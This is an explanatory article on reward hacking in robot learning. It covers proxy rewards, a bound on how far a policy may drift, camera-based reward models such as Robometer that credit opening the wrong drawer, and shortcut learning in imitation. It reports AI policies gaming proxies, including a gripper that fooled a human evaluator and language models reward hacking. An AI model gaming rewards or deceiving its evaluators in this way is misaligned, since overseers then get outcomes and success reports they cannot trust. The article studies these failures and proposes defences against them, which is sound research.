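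An omitted quantity can also drift to an extreme without competing for time. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) removed a penalty for twisting the waist and trained a simulated humanoid to walk on rough ground. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. This policy logged a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%). Bora argues that even a slight incidental benefit from twisting will push a joint in one direction until something stops it, and here only the mechanical limit did. This is one policy in one simulator, but the statistics a developer would normally watch did not reveal the problem.

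Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied two remedies. The first makes the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, which is the aim of penalties on a robot's impact. The second lets the person revise the objective as the work proceeds, each time naming the attributes where a little more effort would currently do the most good. In the example above, the person would ask for vacuuming until it has had 30 minutes, and then for attention to the worktops. The person's situation improves as long as the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than the person can respond. If the robot might destroy things for a tiny gain, the strategy with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately.

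### More capable robots

Krakovna and colleagues had suggested that better learning can make reward errors matter more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and a video game. They trained policies of different sizes, the largest with between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at some policy size.

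One traffic proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Small networks controlling a self-driving car merged it onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the people on the ramp were stuck. An engineer who had tested only the small networks would have seen a sensible policy and no trend that predicted this failure. In most of the settings, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so a good correlation in early tests did not rule out such failures.

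Later experiments, mostly on language models, cast doubt on whether this is a general law. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests. More capable models had smaller gaps, though even the best had some. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak automatic grader. For all three, stronger graders initially rejected about 39% of newly credited items, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger models also did better work. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), however, found a threshold in model size much like those Pan and colleagues saw.

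Greater ability makes both the honest method and the exploit easier, which may explain some of the disagreement. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small language models that had switched from hacking to solving problems properly went back to hacking when proper solutions received too little reward. With easier problems, one of the models kept solving them honestly. When the experimenters limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models returned to hacking sooner. None of these experiments used a household robot, but if the same holds for robots, one that can't yet fold a shirt would be more likely to stuff it into the drawer than one that folds well.

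### Why a small average error is not enough

A reward model with a very small average error can still be exploited, because that average depends on which examples it includes, and training changes which examples occur.

Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 recorded attempts at clearing a table, and 10 of them end with everything in the drawer. The model gives those 10 a score of 1 when they should get 0, and scores all the others correctly, so its average error is 0.001. If putting everything in the drawer is also the fastest method and the reward includes a small penalty for time, training will favour that method. Once the policy uses it every time, the model is wrong by 1 on every attempt. The policy's regret, which is the gap between its true reward and the best possible, is then near its maximum.

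According to *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), hacking occurs when a proxy looks good because it matches the true reward on familiar behaviour, but optimizing it leads to unfamiliar behaviour where the two no longer match. In the traffic simulation, human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so their driving did not show that average speed was a bad measure.

A reward model can also rank outcomes correctly but train a robot slowly. If it scores a messy table 0.500 and a clean one 0.501, the ranking is correct, but the difference gives the robot very little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proved that learning can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate ranking, so a less accurate reward model can produce faster real improvement. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test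 of reward models, poorly predicted which reward model would train the better language model. Slow learning is a separate problem from shortcuts, but it means that a developer can't choose a reward model by its test accuracy alone.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If the trouble starts when training moves into unfamiliar behaviour, one answer is to limit how far it moves. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy that people already trust, such as one that copies human operators. They call a proxy *r*-correlated if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They count a result as reward hacking only if the new policy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

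To measure how far a policy has moved, they compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Write μ for these frequencies. The distance is

χ² = average under the new policy of (μnew / μbase − 1).

It is 0 if the policies behave identically, and it becomes very large if the new policy often does something the base policy did rarely. Their theorem gives a minimum for the change in true reward:

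Δtrue / σtrue ≥ (1/*r*) × [Δproxy / σproxy − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)]

Here Δ is the new policy's average reward minus the base policy's, and σ is the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. A gain on the proxy counts for the new policy, and distance from the base policy counts against it, more heavily when the correlation is weak.

We can apply the formula to the table-clearing robot by treating each attempt as one decision. The proxy reward is 1 if the tabletop is empty, while the true reward is 1 only if everything is in its proper place. The base policy uses the drawer once in 100 attempts, which makes the correlation between the two rewards 0.98.

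| | Base policy | Cautious change | Always the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the table alone | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Clears it properly | 49% | 73.5% | 0% |
| Uses the drawer | 1% | 1.5% | 100% |
| Proxy reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| True reward | 0.49 | 0.735 | 0 |
| χ² | 0 | 0.25 | 99 |
| Minimum change in true reward, in standard deviations | 0 | +0.41 | −0.99 |

The cautious policy has a guaranteed improvement, which a developer who knew the correlation could calculate without seeing the true reward. The drawer policy has a higher proxy score but no guaranteed improvement. The cautious policy also puts the family's homework in the drawer slightly more often than before, but this isn't hacking under this definition because the overall result is better.

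The theorem assumes that the new policy does nothing the base policy never does. If the base policy had never used the drawer, the proxy and the true reward would have agreed on everything it did, so their correlation would be exactly 1 and the formula would give no penalty on distance. The theorem would not cover a policy that then discovered the drawer. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. Their method has the same limit, because the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in situations the base policy never visits, and the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad.

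Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The grid world's proxy reward also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Training on the proxy alone cut the robot's true reward from the base policy's 5.86 to 2.35, while training with a χ² penalty raised it to 9.17. In the traffic and glucose simulations, the penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the best version achieved only about a fifth of that improvement.

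These figures use the best penalty strength for each setting. Finding it required a measure of the true reward, which a home robot's developer would not have. This problem is less serious because the χ² penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

The penalty has to measure how the new policy differs from the base policy in the states it reaches as well as the actions it chooses. Developers of language models usually penalize only differences in action probabilities, measured by KL divergence. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step took the patient far outside the healthy range, and training with penalties on action probabilities failed to improve on the base policy. A robot arm that drifts a few millimetres towards the glassware at each step could go wrong in the same way.

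### A robot with only a few chores

The encouraging theorem about finite lists applies to a robot that vacuums, wipes and loads the dishwasher if the robot only chooses among fixed routines. Five routines that it can run or skip give 32 combinations and 496 pairs to compare. A developer could check every pair for a reversal if someone had assigned a true value to each combination.

But even a short list of chores can allow many policies. In the three-room example, the robot either cleans a room properly or leaves it alone. If it can also make a room look clean by pushing the dirt under the rug, there are 27 policies instead of 8. A proxy that gives 1 point for each room that looks clean was perfect for the original 8. With the third option, faking all three rooms scores 3 points but is worth 0, while properly cleaning two and leaving the third alone scores 2 and is worth 2. A neural network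 that sends movement commands to every joint has far more ways to carry out each chore, and its choices vary almost continuously, so the theorem about all stochastic policies is more relevant.

Adding chores also creates more ways for them to interfere with each other. Wang and Huang assume that the number of qualities worth checking grows with the number of pairs of tools an AI system can combine. If the same is true of household chores, a robot with 4 chores has 6 pairs to consider, and one with 20 has 190. For example, a robot might wipe up after raw chicken and then wipe the table with the same sponge, and each job could pass its own check if neither check covers the sponge. The growth rate is an assumption, and many pairs of chores surely don't interact, but a robot with few chores is easier to check thoroughly.

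Training in simulation weakens the finite-list result further. A simulator that gets friction or breakage wrong can rank two policies in the wrong order even if the reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that the conditions that guarantee a safe simplified reward on a finite list don't guarantee a safe simplified model of the world.

The theorems don't give the probability that a robot will find a shortcut, and four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies led to no misalignment. Hackability also doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does. In the vacuuming example, the worst division of the hour loses 29% of the best possible value, which the resident can recover by wiping the worktops. A robot that permanently loses a letter by throwing it away to clear the table faster is hackable in the same sense.

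## Rewards judged by a model watching through a camera

A developer can have a person watch the robot and judge what it did, instead of writing a test for a finished chore. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early system of this kind, developed with DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A program found the reward function that best explained these choices, and reinforcement learning trained a simulated robot on that function. The robot learned to do a backflip from around 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

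The gripper that fooled a human evaluator also learned this way. It hovered in front of the camera, where it appeared to be grasping the object. Once someone noticed the trick, the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

A single training run for a robot arm can involve thousands of attempts, which is a lot for a person to watch. Developers therefore increasingly have the attempts judged by a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tried this with a general-purpose model not adapted to the task. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and put it in place, and the model's judgment of the video was the only reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often reported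 success when the arm had only picked up the nut.

Their remedy is to improve the instruction that the model receives, using three to ten demonstrations of the task. They cut each demonstration off at every moment, which yields many clips of an unfinished task and a few of a finished one. A second model then rewrites the instruction repeatedly, and a rewrite survives only if it raises

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

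The second term has a small weight because false successes do so much harm in training. With this weighting, an instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, so Gumbsch and colleagues run the search several times and keep the best result. The improved instructions helped simulated arms learn, and let a real arm learn to put a lid on a pot. But all the unfinished clips come from demonstrations of the right task. If nobody has recorded a robot putting the lid on the wrong pot, nothing in the clips leads the search to favor an instruction that rules this out.

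### RoboReward and Robometer

Other researchers have trained vision-language models specifically to score robots. The main difficulty is that most robot recordings show successes, while a reward model also has to recognize failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made examples of failure from successful videos by cutting them short or changing their instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They added real successes and failures that people had scored, for a total of 45,072 training examples with scores from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They used these to train two versions of an existing model, Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

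On a test set that people had checked, the larger version's scores were off by 0.67 points on average. This was the best result among 22 models, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller version's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

Lee and colleagues then used the 8-billion-parameter model as the reward for a real robot arm on two tasks. They compared it with a person's verdicts and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data. The figures are success rates over 20 trials.

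| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, the difference between 80% and 90% is only two successes. The larger differences are more convincing and show that a reward model can replace much of the human judging.

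RoboReward gives one score to a whole attempt. Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, introduced, can score every moment of it. They built it from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. It learned to make three predictions:

- **Progress.** In a successful demonstration, the target rises evenly from the start of the clip to 1 at the end.
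- **Success.** The model predicts whether the task is complete at each frame.
- **Preference.** Given two videos and an instruction, the model predicts which video follows the instruction better.

The comparisons make failed recordings useful, because nobody has to decide whether a failure got 30% or 60% of the way. Liang and colleagues also paired videos with instructions for other tasks, setting the progress target to zero, and played parts of successful videos backwards to imitate a robot undoing its work. On recordings from settings not in the training data, the average gap in final reward between successes and failures was 0.08 when the model trained on progress alone. Adding comparisons widened the gap to 0.24, and adding failed recordings widened it to 0.32.

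On a real robot arm, training with rewards from Robometer raised success from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while training with the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward reached 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while the RoboReward policy finished at 20%. Liang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to false successes. RoboReward frequently gave its maximum score when the robot did something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. They report that with Robometer, the robot learned to avoid moving the wrong object.

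The Robometer paper acknowledges that the model has no direct information about contact forces or grasp stability. A robot holding a wine glass too loosely could receive a good score until the glass starts to slip.

### A robot that opens more of the right drawers and more of the wrong ones

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Robometer has a similar problem with wrong objects, and that the usual tests don't reveal it. In the main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer is already partly open. A wrong-object failure occurs when the arm fails at the requested task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further.

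The arm's policy was a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a series of movements. It had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Luo and colleagues trained it further with different rewards, using 5,040 attempts in each run, and tested every resulting policy from the same 512 starting conditions. As a control, they trained some policies on the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The policy began with 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-object failures, and changed as follows:

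| Reward | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

All five Robometer runs raised both numbers. The control runs used the same cabinet, starting policy and training method, so the learned reward must have caused the extra wrong-object failures. When Luo and colleagues added three more runs for each of the two rewards, the rate of wrong-object failures was still 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's measurement.

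They also tested policies from three runs of each kind on a real arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one, for 120 trials per condition. The original policy opened the wrong drawer and failed in 8.3% of trials. This rate rose to 24.2% after training with Robometer and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measurement. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measurement. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between the two training methods is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 points.

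In a home, the Robometer-trained robot would open the wrong drawer more often than the right one, even though its success rate had improved. If success were all that mattered, this wouldn't be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the true reward went up. It would be reward hacking only if the harm of opening the wrong drawer outweighed the extra successes.

### Why the usual checks miss it

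Developers usually check that a reward model scores successes above failures and that the robot succeeds more often after training. Robometer passes both checks on the drawer task.

A common measure for the first check is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. On the original policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone.

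The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, in which the arm usually made little progress. Robometer separated successes from these other failures with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall value is therefore

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

The overall figure would still have been 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success. A small average error can mislead a developer in the same way.

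Lee and colleagues had found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of the robots trained with it. The drawer results don't contradict this, since Robometer is fairly accurate and the robot did succeed more often. But neither the reward model's accuracy nor the robot's success rate measures what the robot does when it fails.

To find out what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores fell almost to zero, so the type of task mattered. With "open the top drawer", videos of the arm opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and videos of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60, although the top-drawer videos should now have scored higher. Robometer's score depended on whether a drawer had opened, and hardly at all on whether it was the drawer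 named in the instruction.

Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" doesn't solve this, because wrong-object failures then score higher (about +0.02) than successes (about −0.07).

Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on more examples of the right action performed on the wrong object in the same scene, because pairing a drawer video with an instruction about a cup doesn't teach a model to tell drawers apart. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) offer some support for using such examples in *Position*. Giving a vision-language model descriptions of typical failures before it scored a robot helped little or not at all. Adding videos of those failures improved its rankings on simpler tasks, where failures were visually obvious, such as grabbing the wrong object. This suggests that a written description of the wrong-drawer mistake isn't enough.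 Developers may need to provide video of it, and far more mistakes are possible in a home than anyone can film.

### How training changes the mix of outcomes

The second check passes because training takes attempts away from low-scoring failures and gives them to anything that scores better. This follows from a common form of training, which raises the reward while penalizing distance from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy produces attempt *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the reward model scores that attempt *r*ᵢ, and the new policy produces it with probability *q*ᵢ. Training then maximizes

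Σ *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − β Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

The first sum is the average score. The second is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and β sets how heavily it counts. The new probabilities must add up to 1, which we can enforce by subtracting a constant *c* for each unit of probability. At the best policy, a small change in any *q*ᵢ makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

*r*ᵢ − β log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) − β − *c* = 0.

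Since β and *c* are the same for every attempt, log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) equals *r*ᵢ/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

*q*ᵢ ∝ *p*ᵢ × exp(*r*ᵢ/β).

Each attempt's new probability is its old probability times a factor that grows with its score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimization.

On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. With β at 0.5, the rule gives:

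| Outcome | Old share | Mean score | exp(score/0.5) | Old share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 61.9 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 47.8 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 98.5 | 47% |

Success and wrong-object failure both grow at the expense of other failures, even though successes score slightly higher. The actual shares after training were 27.4% for success and 25.0% for wrong-object failure. We shouldn't read much into how close these are, because we chose β for illustration and treated every attempt in a class as scoring the class mean. Scores actually vary within each class, and the exponential gives extra weight to the highest ones.

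Luo and colleagues did the calculation more carefully, reweighting all 512 individual attempts and choosing β to match the rise in reward from training. They predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Reweighting can't account for behaviour that the starting policy never produced, so some underestimate is unsurprising.

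When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the mean of all attempts. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so they became more common. Keeping the policy closer to where it started only slows this increase, because the starting policy already opens the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven.

Success can improve at first and then collapse as optimization pressure increases. Luo and colleagues had a second starting policy, with a different cabinet layout, for which Robometer gave wrong-object failures a higher mean score (0.70) than successes (0.63). The policy began with 23.0% successes and 16.6% wrong-object failures. The same calculation with class means gives about 36% successes and 30% wrong-object failures at β = 0.5. Under the stronger pressure of β = 0.02, it gives 4% successes and 96% wrong-object failures.

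Something similar happened in a smaller experiment by Luo and colleagues, who froze the policy network and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed sets of random numbers for the policy to start from. In two runs with one training algorithm, successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Selectors trained on the simulator's measurement reached 54 and 58 successes, so the robot could have done the task.

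### Predicting the mistake before training

The rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, so it can predict a problem before training begins. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second simulated task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube largely by position rather than colour, so an attempt that stacked the decoy took the place of one that would have stacked the target.

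Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from what Luo and colleagues call the second position. When the decoy was nearly red, position affected the score more than which cube the arm had picked up. They therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks if the decoy was in the second position, but not if the two cubes were swapped. They also predicted no increase in a third arrangement, where the target was in the first position and training used both the near-red decoy and a blue one, because Robometer's scores separated the blue cube from the target more clearly and, over both decoys together, favoured the target's position.

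All three predictions were correct. With the near-red decoy in the second position, training with Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the simulator's verdict eliminated them. In the other two arrangements, training with Robometer eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success to 88% and 84%. A developer who tested only one of those two arrangements would have seen excellent results and no sign that swapping two cubes could make the robot stack the wrong one most of the time.

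Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check for developers to run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

In the experiments, the check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video. It gave the right answer in all nine cases, and seven of the predictions were made before training. This is impressive, but the nine cases come from only two tasks and mostly from one reward model, so they are far from independent.

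The last step also requires some judgement about which attempts to compare. On the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer can replace any other attempt, so its score is compared with the mean of all attempts. For stacking, decoy stacks are compared only with target stacks. If Luo and colleagues had used the drawer comparison for stacking when the target was in the second position, they would have raised a false alarm, because decoy stacks scored 0.52 on average, well above the overall mean of 0.34 but below the 0.73 for target stacks. Someone checking a robot that clears tables would have to know which mistakes can replace which successes, and this may not be obvious in advance.

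### Putting the other objects back

If a reward model gives credit for moving the wrong object, one repair is to remove that movement from the images it scores. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state and returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position. They left the robot and the named object where they were, rendered new images, and gave these to the same Robometer. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looked like one in which no drawer had moved.

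On the drawer task, this reduced the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean score of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused problems, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the repaired policies succeeded about as often as the ordinary Robometer policies but had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2%.

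Producing new images without moving anything back didn't help, so the benefit came from returning the objects to their places.

A simpler fix would be to give no reward if any unnamed object moves. Luo and colleagues tried this with a tolerance of 1 millimetre, and it failed badly on the drawer task. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had moved another drawer by more than that, probably because drawers in a cabinet are easy to nudge, so the rule removed the reward for almost every success. After training, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts. Wrong-object failures fell from 72 to 29, but mainly because the robot now accomplished very little.

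A developer with labelled examples can instead train a classifier for the specific task. Luo and colleagues trained a small one to recognize success in the drawer task, using 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled. Training the second starting policy on the classifier's outputs raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's gave no further benefit. For a single chore in a known setting, a narrow classifier may therefore judge success better, but each chore would need new labels.

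Returning objects to their places needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that tracks where everything is. Developers can train in simulation and transfer the policy, as Luo and colleagues did, but the method can't correct rewards for a robot learning from camera images in someone's home. It also depends on the instruction naming the right objects, as "open the middle drawer" does. "Clear the table" names none of the things the robot has to move.

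The repair could also hide damage. If the robot knocks over a glass while opening the drawer, the procedure would stand the glass up again before the reward model received the images, so knocking it over would not lower the robot's reward.

Both the check and the repair address kinds of failure that someone has already named. Luo and colleagues knew to look for the wrong drawer and the wrong cube. Their check would need more labels to catch a robot that opens the right drawer but pulls off its handle, or that puts the right plate into a dishwasher full of clean dishes.

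### When a verdict starts the next step

Errors in a reward model do harm during training, but a faulty success detector can also cause a trained robot to make mistakes if the detector's output determines when the planner chooses the next step.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared several ways of deciding when the planner should take over on a simulated two-armed robot. On long tasks, the robot succeeded 57.4% of the time with a success detector, 52.4% when the planner took over every eight seconds, and 43.5% when the planner estimated beforehand how long each step would take. On short tasks, the detector made little difference. These results somewhat overstate the detector's benefit, because it received information from the simulator, such as which objects were touching.

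Hu and colleagues then changed some of the detector's verdicts at random. At an error rate of 10%, performance improved slightly, possibly because a false success returns control to the planner sooner, and more frequent planning generally helped in their other tests. At 30% and 50%, false successes reduced performance drastically, probably because the planner moved on before the step was complete. False failures did less harm, since the robot could keep working until a later check was correct.

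But a real detector's errors are likely to be harder to recover from than random ones. Hu and colleagues point out that a detector that wrongly rejects a finished step may go on rejecting it for a long time, because the scene hardly changes from one check to the next. False successes should persist too, since a detector that can't distinguish two drawers will probably give the same wrong answer at every check.

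Robometer's errors in predicting success can favor wrong-object failures over real successes. Liang and colleagues' method for training robots without supervision penalizes the robot at each step, reduces that penalty by the robot's predicted progress, and ends the attempt when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied this threshold to stored drawer attempts from the experiment with the selector. Wrong-object failures passed it 89% of the time, but real successes only 73%. The failures also passed it earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes, so a robot that opens the wrong drawer stops receiving penalties sooner. Training the full policy on this combined reward raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1.

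In a kitchen, a mistake like this can spread to later steps. If the robot opens the placemat drawer and the detector identifies it as the cutlery drawer, the planner's next instruction may be to put the forks away. The robot can follow that instruction perfectly and put the forks in with the placemats, and a final check that tests only whether the forks are in a drawer will pass.

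## Learning from demonstrations and spoken instructions

Copying people seems to avoid the trouble with rewards. A policy that learns only by imitation never receives a score for an empty tabletop, so training can't push it towards easier ways of emptying one. If no demonstrator swept the homework into a drawer, the robot has no recording from which to learn to do it. Nobody has to write down everything that matters either, because recordings of a person carefully clearing a table also show them steering around the glasses. Copying is also effective. Salvador (2026) notes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's robots did far better in unfamiliar homes with the company's recordings of human behaviour than without them.

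Pure imitation gives a robot no reason to search for exploits. But recordings of what a person did don't show why they did it, and developers rarely train a robot by imitation alone.

### Cues that happened to be there

Suppose a robot learns from 100 recordings in one kitchen. In 50 of them the operator clears the table in the evening, with the lamp on. In the other 50 the operator lays the table in the morning, with the lamp off. A policy could learn to choose the task from either the spoken instruction or the lamp and still match every recording. If the resident says "lay the table" one evening with the lamp on, a policy that relies on the lamp will clear it.

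Researchers call this shortcut learning. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, divide what a robot observes into factors that should determine its action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and factors that shouldn't, such as the camera angle or the background. Shortcut learning can arise when the two kinds of factor go together in the training data. For two equally large collections of recordings that have nothing in common, the strength of this link is

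4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* adds up the variety of both kinds of factor within each collection, measured in bits. A value of 1 means that each kind of factor completely reveals the other, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Each half of the kitchen data has one task and one kind of light, so *C* is 0 and the link is 1. If each half had four equally common tasks and four equally common kinds of light, each of the four sources of variety would contribute 2 bits, and the link would fall to 4/12, or 0.33. It would disappear if both halves contained the same tasks and the same lighting in the same proportions.

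Xing and colleagues tested for shortcuts on a real robot arm with π0, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. They trained it further on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one camera position and demonstrations of a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave the second instruction with the first camera position, the arm carried out the first instruction. It succeeded in 20% of such mismatched tests. Adding recordings of a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. Adding computer-generated views of the original recordings from the other position raised success to 55%.

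More variety doesn't always help. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success in the mismatched tests dropped to zero. A company that films laundry in one home, dishes in a second and bed-making in a third could have the same problem, even with a much larger dataset. Open X-Embodiment, a public dataset of more than a million robot recordings, combines many separately filmed collections. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on it instead picked up a Coke can, a task from a different collection.

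An operator's knowledge can create misleading cues too. In *KinetIQ Ascend*, the robotics company Humanoid points out that an operator has a longer memory than the policy and may see the scene from a different viewpoint. An operator might throw away a yellow sponge because it touched raw chicken ten minutes earlier. If the policy sees only the current image, it learns from the recording that yellow sponges go in the bin.

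### Changing the words or the room

Ordinary tests can miss all of this. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, tests policies on the tasks they trained on, with the objects moved very slightly. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes, and success fell close to zero when objects moved to new positions or the task changed. One policy, told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, reached for a can of alphabet soup standing in the bottle's place. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the empty space. Given "xxx" as the instruction, it made almost the same movements.

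If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the instruction adds no information, so a policy can ignore it and perform just as well during training. A more informative test gives a different instruction in a familiar scene. *Harness VLA* (2026) describes two tests in LIBERO-PRO. One changes the instruction to specify another valid object or goal, and the other swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction the same.

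Newer models do better, but unevenly. *RageVLA* (2026) presents a model trained for robustness and reports an average success rate of 52% when the task changes. The rate was 96% on the tasks that varied the object to pick up, but only 20% on those that varied the goal.

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy follows the instruction or a visual cue when the two conflict. A real two-armed robot had to place a cup on the left or the right. In the recordings, the purple cup always went left and the green cup always went right. In a second version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup went left. The tests then paired each instruction with the cue for the opposite side. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model, and SmolVLA-V1 is the same design built on an older vision-language model.

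| Policy | Cue | Success, usual pairing | Success, wrong pairing | Followed the cue, wrong pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Cup colour | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | Cup colour and towel | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | Cup colour | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | Cup colour and towel | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last policy would have scored perfectly on an ordinary test, yet it ignored the instruction every time the towel contradicted it. Each row describes a single trained policy, so another training run could easily change the exact percentages. But the differences between the two models show that the data alone don't determine whether a policy takes the shortcut. In simulation, the larger π0 and π0.5 followed a misleading camera angle in 99% and 100% of mismatched trials. SmolVLA never did, but it completed the task in only 10% of those trials.

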